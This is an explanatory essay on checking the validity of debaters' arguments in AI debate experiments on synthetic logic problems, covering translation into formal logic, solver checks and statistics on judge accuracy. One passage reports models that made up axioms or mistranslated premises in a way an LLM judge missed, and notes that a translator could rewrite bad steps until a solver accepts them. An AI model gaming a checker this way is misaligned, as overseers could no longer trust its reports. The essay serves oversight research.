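- Charlie is blue.
- If someone is young and not kind then they are big.
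- If someone is blue then they are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet.

In one example, the search has to prove that Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue and therefore kind, and kind people are young, so Charlie is young. Charlie is also big, and someone who is big and young is quiet. This last rule has two conditions, so the search has to prove both, and the proof becomes a tree with two branches. A debater who writes "Charlie is young, so Charlie is quiet" has covered only one branch. The step passes when checked against the whole context, which includes the fact that Charlie is big, but fails when checked against only the premises the debater cited.

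Some ProofWriter questions have more than 3,000 proofs. For these questions, the label "misleading" is unreliable because a line that departs from one proof may belong to another. The number of steps also depends on which proof the search finds first. A researcher could instead check whether a line appears in any proof of the answer, since the dataset supplies all of them.

PrOntoQA-OOD extends PrOntoQA to a complete set of deduction rules and to proofs that combine them, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). One of the added rules is proof by contradiction, which is natural in a debate: "Suppose Fae were herbivorous, as my opponent says. Then Fae would not be a carnivore. But every cat is a carnivore." The debater supposes the first sentence without believing it, but Saparov and He's program would mark it invalid. A checker for such arguments needs to treat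 the sentence as a supposition, let later lines use it, and discard it and everything that depends on it once the debater reaches a contradiction.

### Open and closed worlds

The eight sentences about Charlie also show why negation is difficult. Erin is young, and someone who is young and not kind is big, so whether Erin is quiet depends on whether Erin is kind. The sentences do not establish whether Erin is kind.

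ProofWriter has two versions that treat such gaps differently. In the closed-world version, anything the context does not prove is false. Nothing proves that Erin is kind, so Erin is not kind, which makes Erin big and therefore quiet. In the open-world version, it is unknown whether Erin is kind, so it is also unknown whether Erin is quiet. The same debater's argument that Erin is quiet is therefore sound in the closed-world version and unsound in the open-world version.

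The closed world also undermines the test on cited premises. A debater can't cite a sentence showing that Erin is not kind, because the claim rests on the absence of a proof that she is. To check it, the program has to search the whole context. For this reason, when Tafjord and colleagues verified proofs one step at a time, they could fully verify the open-world proofs but only partly verify the closed-world ones. An added premise can also overturn a previously valid closed-world step. If one debater invents the premise "Erin is blue", then Erin becomes kind, and the opponent's correct argument that she is not kind fails unless the checker keeps the invented premise out of the context.

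Even under the open-world assumption, the checker has to use the same logic as the answer key. In another ProofWriter problem, the lion is not big, and anything that chases the lion is big. In classical logic, it follows that the lion does not chase itself. But ProofWriter applies its rules only from conditions to conclusions, and Tafjord and colleagues do not list this statement among the nine that follow from the problem. A classical prover would therefore accept a debater's proof of a statement that the dataset treats as unknown.

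The debaters also need to be told which logic applies, and telling them may not be enough. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) built pairs of problems in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Both problems in a pair had the same premises and conclusion, but changing one stated rule of the logic reversed the answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash got both answers right for 4.4% of the pairs when it answered directly and 88.1% when it could reason first.

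### Time-outs and "unknown"

Saparov and He's search always finishes, because each problem has few rules and they form no loops. ProofWriter rules can form loops. In one problem, people who are both rough and white are smart, and smart people are rough. To prove that Dave is rough, a backward search tries to prove that he is smart, which may lead it back to trying to prove that he is rough, and so on forever. The program can avoid this by keeping track of which goals it is already working on.

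No program can decide whether every inference in full first-order logic is valid, so a prover needs a time limit. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) avoids this problem by using formulas with at most two variables, for which a program can always find the answer eventually. Without such a restriction, a checker will sometimes stop before it finds a proof, even though one may exist.

Canoğlu and Qara therefore leave out steps that the prover fails to prove, but do not treat the failure as evidence that a step is wrong. Andrieu and Sileo similarly counted an inference as invalid only if a program found a countermodel, and discarded 15 candidates on which the provers ran out of time. In a debate, a step that times out needs its own label. If it were counted as invalid, debaters who made longer or more complicated arguments would appear to make more mistakes. Testing steps against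 a few cited premises also reduces time-outs, because the prover has less to search through.

A countermodel is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Rabern and colleagues give a small one for the inference from ∀x (F(x) → G(x)) and G(a) to F(a). In terms of cats, the inference is "Every cat is a carnivore, and Rex is a carnivore, so Rex is a cat." The countermodel is a world with two animals, both carnivores. Only the first is a cat, and Rex is the second. Both premises are true in this world and the conclusion is false, so the inference is invalid. Finding a countermodel can be difficult, but checking one only requires working out whether each sentence is true in it.

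Countermodels are also a way to defend the answer "unknown". In the problem with the loop, the only fact in the context is that Dave is round, and the query is whether Dave is rough. No chain of inferences ends in "unknown", so a program that searches for a path to the target cannot find one. Zheng and colleagues left the "unknown" questions out of their experiments on ProofWriter and on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people.

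One way to find the answer is to derive everything that follows from the context. Anne is white, so Anne is smart and therefore rough. Charlie is young, so Charlie is smart and therefore rough. Because Charlie is both rough and young, Charlie is also blue. Nothing more follows, and none of these five conclusions is about Dave, so under ProofWriter's rules the answer is "unknown" in the open world and "false" in the closed one.

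A debater would find it hard to present such a search convincingly, because the search can be incomplete even if every line in it is valid. Language models often stop searching too early. On the hard problems in the ProverQA dataset, Canoğlu and Qara's models answered "uncertain" for 47.4% of the questions that had a definite answer. These arguments were about half as long as the successful ones, but most of their steps were valid, so a checker that only looked for invalid steps would find little wrong with them.

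A better argument gives two countermodels. In one, Dave is round and has no other properties, and in the other he is round and rough. Anne and Charlie have their five derived properties in both. Every sentence in the context is true in both models, so the context doesn't determine whether Dave is rough. A program can check this without any search by evaluating each sentence once in each model.

Whether debaters can produce such arguments depends on the model. In Rabern and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 86.3% of questions about which conclusions follow, but built a correct countermodel for only 10.0% of invalid arguments. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did so for 98.7%.

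## Turning debate prose into steps a program can check

A grammar-based parser can read PrOntoQA's sentences, but debaters write to persuade a judge and do not follow that grammar. They leave out steps, argue from claims they do not believe, agree on some points and attack each other's reasoning. Before a program can check their arguments, someone or something has to split the prose into separate claims and record what each claim depends on.

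### What a transcript adds to a proof

| In the transcript | Example | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a vertebrate." | Test it against the cited premises and against the context, and record the length of the gap. |
| Supposition | "Suppose Fae were herbivorous." | Let later lines use it, and label every line that depends on it. |
| Concession | "I accept that Fae is a vertebrate." | Record the agreement, but check the claim separately. |
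| Reference | "As I showed, Fae is herbivorous." | Link it to the earlier line and copy that line's result. |
| Rhetoric | "My opponent is clutching at straws." | Keep the text, but leave it out of the check. |
| Rebuttal | "Your third step does not follow." | Check the third step, then mark the rebuttal right or wrong. |

Suppositions need the most bookkeeping. With each line, the checker can store a list of the suppositions that line depends on. If the debater refutes a supposition, the checker can leave it off the list for the conclusion that it is false. A line supports the debater's answer only if its list is empty. Without this rule, a debater could say "suppose Fae hunts mice", build an argument on it and treat the result as proven.

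Proof by contradiction also conflicts with the earlier advice to test whether cited premises are consistent, because the debater is trying to show that they are not. The checker should skip that test inside a supposition and end the supposition at the first contradiction, since a general prover could derive any statement from a contradiction.

Conceding a premise does not make it grounded. If Alice accepts Bob's invented rule that vertebrates are herbivorous, Bob's argument is still unsound, although a judge could reasonably treat the rule as settled between them. A careless translation could also turn a supposition, such as "Even if vertebrates were herbivorous, Fae would still be a carnivore", into a concession.

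Rhetoric often contains a claim. "Everyone knows that vertebrates eat plants" should go to the premise check as "vertebrates eat plants." References to earlier claims are simpler, but the checker should not count a repeated claim as a new step, or a debater who repeats one mistake five times will seem to have made five mistakes. If a debater writes "as I showed" and no earlier line matches, the claim is new and unsupported.

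### Checking rebuttals

A rebuttal is a claim about another claim, so the program can check it too. If Bob says Alice's third step does not follow, the checker tests that step, and Bob is right if and only if it fails. If he says the problem never states one of her premises, the checker runs the premise check instead. If he says one of her claims is false, his objection requires a proof that the context refutes the claim.

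One of these objections can be right and the other wrong for the same step. Suppose Alice argues that Fae is a cat and animals are multicellular, so Fae is not herbivorous. Even though Bob is defending the wrong answer, he would be right to object that her conclusion does not follow, but wrong to object that it is false.

When a debater skips a step, "does not follow" is ambiguous, because the conclusion may follow from the context even if it doesn't follow from the cited premises alone. For example, an opponent could object that "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a vertebrate" leaves out the premise that cats are vertebrates, although the reasoning contains no error. It is best to count such objections separately from those that expose real mistakes.

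The checker also has to identify which claim a rebuttal attacks. "Your third step" could mean the third sentence or the third inference, and a wrong guess can lead the checker to mark a valid rebuttal as invalid, or the reverse. If the opponent never made the claim, the checker should record that the rebuttal has no target, because attacking claims an opponent never made is a common way to misrepresent them.

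Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on debaters exposing flaws in each other's arguments. Marking rebuttals this way lets a researcher see which bad steps the opponent caught, which ones nobody attacked, and how often debaters attacked good steps.

### An invented exchange, step by step

In this invented example, Bob defends "Fae is herbivorous" and opens with "Let's not get lost in details. Fae is a cat, so Fae is a vertebrate. Vertebrates are herbivorous, so Fae is herbivorous."

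Alice accepts that Fae is a vertebrate but replies that the problem never states that vertebrates are herbivorous. She goes on: "Suppose Fae were herbivorous. No carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae would not be a carnivore. But Fae is a cat and every cat is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore. Therefore Fae is not herbivorous."

Bob answers that it does not follow that Fae would not be a carnivore, and that, as he showed, Fae is herbivorous.

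| No. | Claim | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fae is a cat. | Bob's premise | grounded |
| 2 | Fae is a vertebrate. | Bob's inference from 1 | valid from the context, with skipped steps |
| 3 | Vertebrates are herbivorous. | Bob's premise | fabricated |
| 4 | Fae is herbivorous. | Bob's inference from 2 and 3 | follows from 2 and 3, but inherits the error in 3 |
| 5 | Fae is a vertebrate. | Alice's concession of 2 | agreed, and true |
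| 6 | The problem does not state 3. | Alice's rebuttal of 3 | right |
| 7 | Fae is herbivorous. | Alice's supposition | needs no support |
| 8 | No carnivore is herbivorous. | Alice's premise | grounded |
| 9 | Fae is not a carnivore. | Alice's inference from 7 and 8 | valid, depends on 7 |
| 10 | Every cat is a carnivore. | Alice's premise | grounded |
| 11 | Fae is a carnivore. | Alice's inference from 1 and 10 | valid |
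| 12 | Fae is not herbivorous. | Alice's inference from 9 and 11, ending supposition 7 | valid, depends on no supposition |
| 13 | 9 does not follow. | Bob's rebuttal of 9 | wrong |
| 14 | Fae is herbivorous. | Bob's reference to 4 | same as 4 |

Alice's argument is sound. Bob fabricated one premise and made one mistaken rebuttal, and his last line adds nothing new. His remark about getting lost in details isn't a claim about Fae, so it has no row.

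Two of these results need more than Saparov and He's program. Its rules only go from conditions to conclusions, so it cannot derive line 9, where Alice reasons backwards from "herbivorous" to "not a carnivore". Also, the context has "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" where Alice writes "No carnivore is herbivorous". A translator might turn these into different formulas with the same meaning, so the premise check has to test for logical equivalence instead of comparing symbols.

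Once the table exists, the checking is routine. The harder part is getting from three speeches to fourteen rows.

### Numbered steps with cited premises

One solution is to have the debaters fill in the table themselves, giving each step a number, a role and a list of the steps it uses. Canoğlu and Qara, and separately Chen and colleagues, had models write proofs in a similar format. If the sentences also have to follow the problem's grammar, a parser can read them without a language model. The program doesn't have to infer which premises support a step or which step a rebuttal attacks, and it can return a badly formed step to the debater before the judge sees it.

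The drawback is that people and models argue differently when they have to fill in a form. Bob would have to list "Vertebrates are herbivorous" as a premise on its own line, where a judge could easily compare it with the context, instead of moving quickly from "cat" to "herbivorous" in a confident paragraph. A judge who rejects his argument in this format might have accepted it as prose. Khan and colleagues found that judges did better with quotations alone than with free argument, which is a reason to expect such a difference.

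Debaters could instead write prose for the judge and numbered steps for the checker, but a debater could then submit a sound proof alongside a misleading speech. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) provides some evidence on how models behave when they write their own formal versions. The models had to translate logic problems into the proof language Lean and prove the answers. When they did both jobs together, they rarely distorted the translation, even under conditions designed to encourage it. When the experiment separated the jobs, GPT-5 made up axioms while proving, which a comparison of the two stages could reveal. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises, and a language model judge did not detect it. Debaters may have more reason to cheat than these models, which had no opponent.

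### How VeriCoT translates and checks prose

The other solution is to let debaters write as they like and have a language model translate their arguments afterwards. Feng, Weir and colleagues designed *VeriCoT* to do this for the reasoning of single models. It translates each step into SMT-LIB, a language for solvers that handle logic and arithmetic, and checks the result with the solver Z3.

Translation has two stages. In the first, a language model receives the step and the vocabulary from earlier steps. It writes a formula using only that vocabulary and notes which words each part of the formula represents. If it cannot express something relevant to the argument, the program uses a second prompt to get new declarations from the model, such as a new predicate. The program adds these to the vocabulary and runs the first stage again. After three such rounds without success, it labels the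 step untranslatable.

In one example, the question is whether a boy named Charlie qualifies for benefits. The first step is that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The second step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The vocabulary has a function for birth years but none for ages, so the first attempt at the second step fails. The second stage then declares a function for a person's age in a given year, and the next attempt succeeds.

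Z3 then compares the new formula with everything established so far:

```
CHECK STEP(step)
  translate the step into a formula
  if that fails: report "untranslatable"
  if the established statements refute the formula: report "contradiction"
  if they prove it: accept the step
  otherwise:
      ask a language model for missing premises from the question,
          the source document or common sense
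      translate them and drop any that conflict with
          the established statements
      if the remaining premises complete the proof: accept the step
      otherwise: report "ungrounded"
```

Charlie's age does not follow from his birth year alone, so the language model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. A language model can also be prompted separately to check whether each added premise comes from the source or is acceptable as common sense.

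Feng and colleagues write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", the program would report a contradiction. By their own definitions, it should report the step as ungrounded. The added premise allows any age up to 18, so Charlie could be 10, and "at most 15" is neither proved nor refuted. The difference matters in a debate because a contradiction shows that a debater's claim is false given the established statements, while an ungrounded claim may be true and only lack support.

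The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to run VeriCoT on three datasets: ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and tax-law questions from SARA.

| Dataset | Chains of reasoning that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, only 3.3% passed when the researchers turned off the search for missing premises. When they showed the model its errors and asked it to revise its reasoning, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to about 60%, but the share of translation failures hardly changed.

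A pass is therefore good evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter, but a failure is hard to interpret. Only 42.5% of all chains both passed and had the right answer, so about a third had the right answer but failed. The totals do not separate chains with bad reasoning from chains that the program handled badly. They also measure whether answers were correct, not whether the formulas captured the prose. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, the solver can prove only that the translated argument follows from the translated premises.

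In one ProofWriter failure, which resembles what happens in debates, the model argues that the mouse eats the tiger, so the tiger visits the mouse, so the mouse is big, so the mouse visits the rabbit. Each link follows from a rule in the context. But the model adds in passing that "no other eating relationships exist", and VeriCoT reports the step as ungrounded. The proof does not need this remark, which is false because the context states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT did not report a contradiction because it collects premises only as steps need them, and it had not yet collected the one about the rabbit.

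To use VeriCoT on debates, researchers would need to keep a separate list of established statements for each debater. Opponents contradict each other on purpose, so with a shared list, whoever spoke second would seem to be wrong. Researchers would also need to restrict the search for premises, because VeriCoT might accept "nothing that hunts mice is herbivorous" as common sense, although the Fae problem does not state it. On a synthetic problem, every added premise should come from the context, and the checker should record that the program added it.

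### InspireDebate's validity score

*InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores debate speeches on six qualities, including clarity, factual accuracy and logical validity. The speeches cover topics such as whether schools should ban junk food. To score validity, a language model first translates the speech into premises and conclusions in first-order logic. With a second prompt, a language model labels each conclusion true, false or unknown, citing the premises and rules it used. The validity score is the share of conclusions that the model accepts as correctly derived.

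A language model decides what is valid, without a solver. The model is prompted to give priority to the ordinary sentences when they disagree with the formulas, so a verdict can rest on the same informal reading that the translation into logic was supposed to replace.

The worked example in the paper shows the risk. The speech argues that schools should ban junk food because it contributes to health problems and schools have a duty to promote well-being. The translation has three premises:

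1. Junk food causes health issues.
2. If something causes health issues, it should be banned.
3. Schools are responsible for promoting health.

The speech never states the second premise, which is the most disputable part of the argument. The translation supplied it.

One conclusion is that if schools are responsible for promoting health, junk food should be banned. The example labels it "true" and cites the third premise as support, but that premise does not mention bans. The formulas also use "JunkFood" both as a property and as the name of a single thing, and no premise connects the two. A solver would reject the conclusion. If we add the obvious missing link, the ban follows from the first two premises, and the premise about schools' responsibility is not needed.

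Wang and colleagues compared their scores with ratings that three people with debating experience gave to both sides of 100 debates. The validity score had a correlation of 0.341 with human judgement, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It is hard to judge the score's logical accuracy from this correlation, because people who rate speeches can also miss invalid steps. On synthetic problems, researchers can compare the scores with known proofs instead.

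### How accurate translation is

Translation involves choosing a vocabulary and writing formulas with it. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice of vocabulary with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". A translator could use a relation between students and exams, a single property of having passed some exam, or a vocabulary that includes grades. All three are defensible, but a solver cannot connect a premise in one vocabulary with a conclusion in another.

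A synthetic problem's context fixes the vocabulary, so the most relevant tests are those that give the translator the vocabulary in advance. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) tested four models this way in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, using a solver to check whether each formula was equivalent to a reference formula. The models scored 72% to 80% on sentences from FOLIO and 84% to 94% on textbook exercises.

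Some of those errors were in the reference formulas. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) inspected 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a dataset that GPT-4 generated. About 42% of the inspected entries in each dataset had a wrong formula. Correcting these formulas raised the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three models tested, from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. On sentences with only one defensible reading, its accuracy was 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS.

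These figures are for single sentences. If errors were independent, a translator with 82.7% accuracy would correctly translate every sentence in a six-sentence argument only about 32% of the time. Sentences about Fae are simpler than most in FOLIO, so a translator should do better on them, but debaters' suppositions and asides make the task harder.

Stronger models also make mistakes on difficult prose. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver found the two formulas equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of rule. When a model diagnosed which translation had gone wrong and redid it, the range rose to between 78.9% and 94.7%. The remaining problems included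 exceptions and nested conditions, which debaters also use, as in "unless my opponent can show otherwise".

Systems that combine translation with a solver can do much better than these figures suggest when researchers score only the final answer. The Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) reported in *Safin-1.5* that its system scored 100% on PrOntoQA, 99.5% on ProofWriter and 88.73% on FOLIO. But the system tries up to three translations and falls back on ordinary reasoning if none yields a proof. Wrong formulas can also produce the right answer, as Brunello and colleagues point out in their survey, whereas a step checker needs the right formula for every step, including the flawed ones.

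### Repaired arguments and broken ones

Invalid steps seem to be harder to translate faithfully than valid ones. A translator can change the verdict on a step in two ways. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls it silent correction when an invalid step becomes a true formula, and error induction when a valid step becomes a false one.

In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged that the system had unfaithfully handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) in students' mathematical proofs and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a matrix transpose. Such mistakes were the most likely source of unfaithful corrections, even though the prompt had told the model to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong. The system also sometimes turned vague steps into stronger claims than the student had made.

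A language model could also correct a debater's premise while translating it. If Bob writes "Carnivores are cats", the model might produce the familiar rule that cats are carnivores, and the premise check would then pass even though Bob reversed the rule. Invented words such as "wumpus" reduce this risk, but the model can still copy the rule's correct direction from the context.

Ordinary translation errors can make a good argument fail the check. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists several, including missing parentheses, invented premises, and the use of both "like" and "likes" for one predicate. If a translator writes "cat" for "Fae is a cat" and "cats" for "Cats are carnivores", the solver treats them as unrelated and rejects a good step.

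Fixing broken translations can introduce more silent corrections. *Safin-1.5* fills gaps with "semantic bridges", extra rules that a language model has approved. One bridge leads from "Harry is smarter" to "Harry is smarter than before". This is sensible if the aim is to answer the question, but in a step checker every bridge is a premise that the debater did not give. The checker should list all the bridges, because some only connect synonyms while others supply the missing part of the argument.

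Researchers can let a translator correct its syntax, but should not let it see whether the solver accepted the step. Otherwise, the translator could keep rewriting a bad step until the solver accepted it. For the same reason, the translator should not know the correct answer to the problem.

Translating back and forth does not reliably catch silent corrections. If the first translation into logic corrects the direction of Bob's rule, the correction carries over into the English version of that formula and then into the second formula, so the two formulas agree. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses errors common to both formulas, so they also used a separate language model to compare the original English with the English translated back from logic. It flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed, although its judgements are unreliable on legal text.

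Synthetic problems offer a more direct test. No sound argument exists for the wrong answer, "Fae is herbivorous", so if the checker accepts an argument for it, the translation or the program must contain an error. Accepting an argument for the correct answer doesn't reveal such an error, because the argument could be sound. To test those arguments, researchers can plant known errors in correct ones, rewrite the arguments as debate prose, and count how many of the errors the translator removes.

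A translator can preserve every verdict and still lose the meaning of the steps. *FaithformBench* gives the extreme example of a translator that turns each valid step into "0 = 0" and each invalid step into "0 = 1". Its verdicts would all be right, but the checker could not use the formulas to identify premises or test later steps. The planted errors should therefore include mistakes in premises as well as in inferences.

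### Lines that do not parse

Some lines will have no usable translation. In one of the tax-law examples, *VeriCoT* rejected a chain of reasoning because it included the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's formulas cannot express a mere possibility. The conclusion did not depend on the remark, and the chain passed once the model removed it.

Lines that cannot be translated need their own category, separate from invalid steps and from steps on which the prover ran out of time. Counting them as invalid would make cautious or colourful debaters seem to reason worse than those who write plainly, but if the checker ignored them, a debater could hide a bad inference in a sentence too tangled to translate.

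The category should cover only lines whose meaning the translator could not express. "Fae hunts mice" uses a predicate that the problem lacks, but its meaning is clear. If the translator adds the predicate to its vocabulary, as VeriCoT does, the checker can parse the sentence and mark it as a fabricated premise. But if the translator also adds a new predicate for "meat-eater", the checker will mark "Fae is a meat-eater" as fabricated, even though the debater may only have meant "carnivore". A researcher has to decide in advance which synonyms to allow.

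An unparseable line also affects the lines after it. The checker can still mark a later step valid if the step follows from the context without that line. Otherwise, the step's status is unknown, and so is the soundness of any argument that depends on it.

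## Measuring how often winning arguments are sound

Once a program has checked every line of a debate, a researcher can mark each debater's argument as sound or unsound and compare these marks with the judge's verdicts. Every debate then belongs in one cell of this table:

| | Winner's argument is sound | Winner's argument is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the correct answer | right answer, with a proof | right answer, without a proof |
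| Judge picks the wrong answer | impossible | wrong answer, from a flawed argument |

Verdict accuracy is the share of debates in the top row. The share in the top left cell is a stricter measure, because it counts only debates in which the judge chose the right answer and the winner had proved it.

To fill in the table, researchers have to decide what counts as a debater's argument. The obvious choice is everything the debater claimed in all their turns. A debater can supply a missing premise in a later turn, so checking only the opening speeches would mark some sound arguments as unsound. It would take less work, though, and there is some evidence that judges pay little attention to later turns. In three pairings of models, Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals after the openings left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged.

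An argument counts as unsound here if it contains a fabricated line, such as "Fae hunts mice", even if the proof does not need that line. Researchers can also report a second count that accepts any argument containing a complete proof. If the program could not fully translate some arguments, researchers can report a range by counting those arguments as sound in one total and unsound in another.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes validity, which is whether an argument holds up, from faithfulness, which is whether it reveals how the debater reached its answer. This section is about validity. Faithfulness matters less here because debaters usually argue for an answer that the experimenter assigned to them.

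### Why a wrong answer has no sound argument

The bottom left cell is empty on three assumptions:

1. The context is consistent, so there is at least one possible situation in which all of its sentences are true.
2. The permitted rules of deduction never lead from true statements to a false one.
3. The answer key is right: the correct answer follows from the context, and the wrong answer is its negation.

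No sound argument ends in the wrong answer. In any situation where the whole context is true, each premise of a sound argument is true because the context states it, and each conclusion is true because it follows from earlier lines that are true. The last line is therefore true. The correct answer is also true in that situation, because it follows from the context, so the last line cannot be the wrong answer, which is the correct answer's negation. Suppositions do not change this, because the final line of a sound argument cannot depend on one.

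The assumptions can fail in practice. The logic problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) sometimes have premises that contradict each other in ways that are hard to notice. In classical logic, anything follows from contradictory premises, so both sides of a debate could have a proof. This is harmless in a test of proof writing, but researchers running a debate experiment should first check each set of premises with a solver and discard the inconsistent ones. Answer keys can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found several apparent labelling errors in FOLIO, including one that probably came from a mistranslated premise.

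If an argument for the wrong answer passes the check, the problem may be faulty rather than the checker. The program also has to compare the argument's last line with the answer the debater defends, because a debater can take only valid steps and still give an answer that doesn't follow from them. In one of Zheng's examples, GPT-4o correctly derived that Bob is green and therefore white, but then gave the wrong answer.

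The checker adds the most information when the verdict is correct, because the winner may or may not have had a proof. When the verdict is wrong, the winner's argument must contain a flaw, so the checker can only identify it.

### An example with 200 debates

Suppose a judge decides 200 debates, with these results:

| Correct side's argument | Debates | Correct side wins | Correct side loses |
|---|---|---|---|
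| Sound | 120 | 105 | 15 |
| Unsound | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The verdict is correct in 150 of 200 debates, or 75%. But a sound argument for the right answer wins only 105 debates, or 52.5%. The remaining 30% of correct verdicts go to unsound arguments.

In 15 of the 50 wrong verdicts in the table, the judge had a complete proof of the right answer but chose the other side, which is a clear failure of judging. In the other 35, neither side made a sound argument, so a better debater might have helped as much as a better judge.

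The 45 correct verdicts on unsound arguments are not necessarily mistakes by the judge, because most experiments ask the judge for the right answer, and a judge who can read the context may work it out alone. Kenton and colleagues made one exception in their 2026 training experiment, where the judge had to reject a solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. An experimenter who wants the judge to reject bad arguments for right answers has to ask for that explicitly, and the judge then has to do more than pick a side.

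When neither side argued soundly, the judge was right in 45 of 80 debates, or 56%. Random guessing would be right in about 40. With so few debates, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 67%, so this judge may have been guessing.

### Difficulty, length and position

The correct side won 87.5% of the debates in which it argued soundly and 56% of those in which it did not. A judge who ignored the arguments could produce the same numbers, so they don't show that the judge rewards sound arguments.

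Suppose 100 of the problems are easy and 100 are hard. The judge solves every easy problem without help and tosses a coin on the hard ones. The debater on the correct side finds a proof for 90 of the easy problems but only 30 of the hard ones.

| Problems | Correct side's argument | Debates | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Sound | 90 | 90 |
| Easy | Unsound | 10 | 10 |
| Hard | Sound | 30 | 15 |
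| Hard | Unsound | 70 | 35 |

The sound arguments win 90 + 15 = 105 of 120 debates, and the unsound ones win 10 + 35 = 45 of 80, just as before. Yet within each level of difficulty, soundness makes no difference to the win rate. The gap of 31 percentage points arises only because sound arguments are more common on the problems the judge finds easy.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight models on true-or-false deductions that required increasingly long chains of reasoning. Most became much less accurate beyond a depth of ten. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to a depth of 16, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close to guessing at 22. If the debaters and the judge are all language models, deeper problems are likely to make both proofs rarer and verdicts worse.

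Deeper problems need longer arguments, which give a debater more chances to make a mistake. The judge may also prefer long or short speeches regardless of their logic, or favour whoever speaks first or last. A researcher can reduce these effects by comparing only debates with the same proof depth and similar lengths, and by running each debate in both orders.

Matched arguments give a cleaner comparison. The researcher takes a sound argument, changes one line to introduce a flaw, and keeps its length, its position and the opponent's speeches the same. Separate runs of the judge then decide the debate with each version. If the correct side wins more often with the sound version, the changed line must be the cause. But an error planted by a researcher may be easier or harder to notice than the errors debaters make on their own.

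Experimenters can easily match conditions less closely than they intended. In one of Elasky's comparisons with consultancy, both conditions used the same questions, but the proposed solution was not always correct in both. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat it as a comparison of the two formats as a whole. For a similar reason, Arkoudas and Batzoglou decline to compare the lengths of different models' successful proofs, since stronger models also solve harder problems.

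### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

A checker that is accurate on single steps can be much less accurate on whole arguments. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, and an argument passes only if the checker accepts every step. If the errors are independent, a sound argument with 10 steps passes with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and one with 20 steps passes with probability of about 67%. Without a correction for this, debaters who write out more of their steps would appear to make sound arguments less often.

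False alarms often come from translation. In one of Zheng's problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, which is trivially true. The translator turned this into the claim that every dog is a pet. The premises did not support that claim, so the program marked the step as unknown and downgraded a flawless argument.

The standard correction for an imperfect test needs two further numbers: the share of sound arguments that pass, *a*, and the share of unsound arguments that pass, *b*. If the true share of sound arguments is *p*, the share that passes should be

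*q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

and rearranging this gives

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the example with 200 debates, the correct side won 150, and 105 of those winning arguments, or 70%, were sound. Suppose the checker passes 82% of sound arguments and 8% of unsound ones. It should then pass about 86 of the 105 sound arguments and 4 of the 45 unsound ones, for a total of 90, or 60% of the 150. This is ten points below the true share. Correcting for the checker's error rates gives (0.60 − 0.08) / (0.82 − 0.08) = 0.70.

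Correcting the estimate also makes it less precise. Even if *a* and *b* are known exactly, dividing by 0.74 widens the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to about 11. If *a* and *b* are close together, the estimate is useless.

To estimate *a*, researchers can rewrite the problem's own proofs as debate speeches and count how many pass. This is better than multiplying error rates for single steps, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the parser misreads one word that the debater uses in five lines, all five may fail. Since longer arguments fail more often, researchers should also estimate *a* separately for short and long arguments.

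Every argument for the wrong answer is unsound, so all 200 of these arguments in the 200 debates should fail the check. If 16 pass, then *b*, the share of unsound arguments that pass, is about 8% for that side. It may be much higher for the correct side, because a program that tests each line against the whole context can accept a bad reason for a true conclusion. Researchers can estimate *b* for the correct side from arguments with planted errors.

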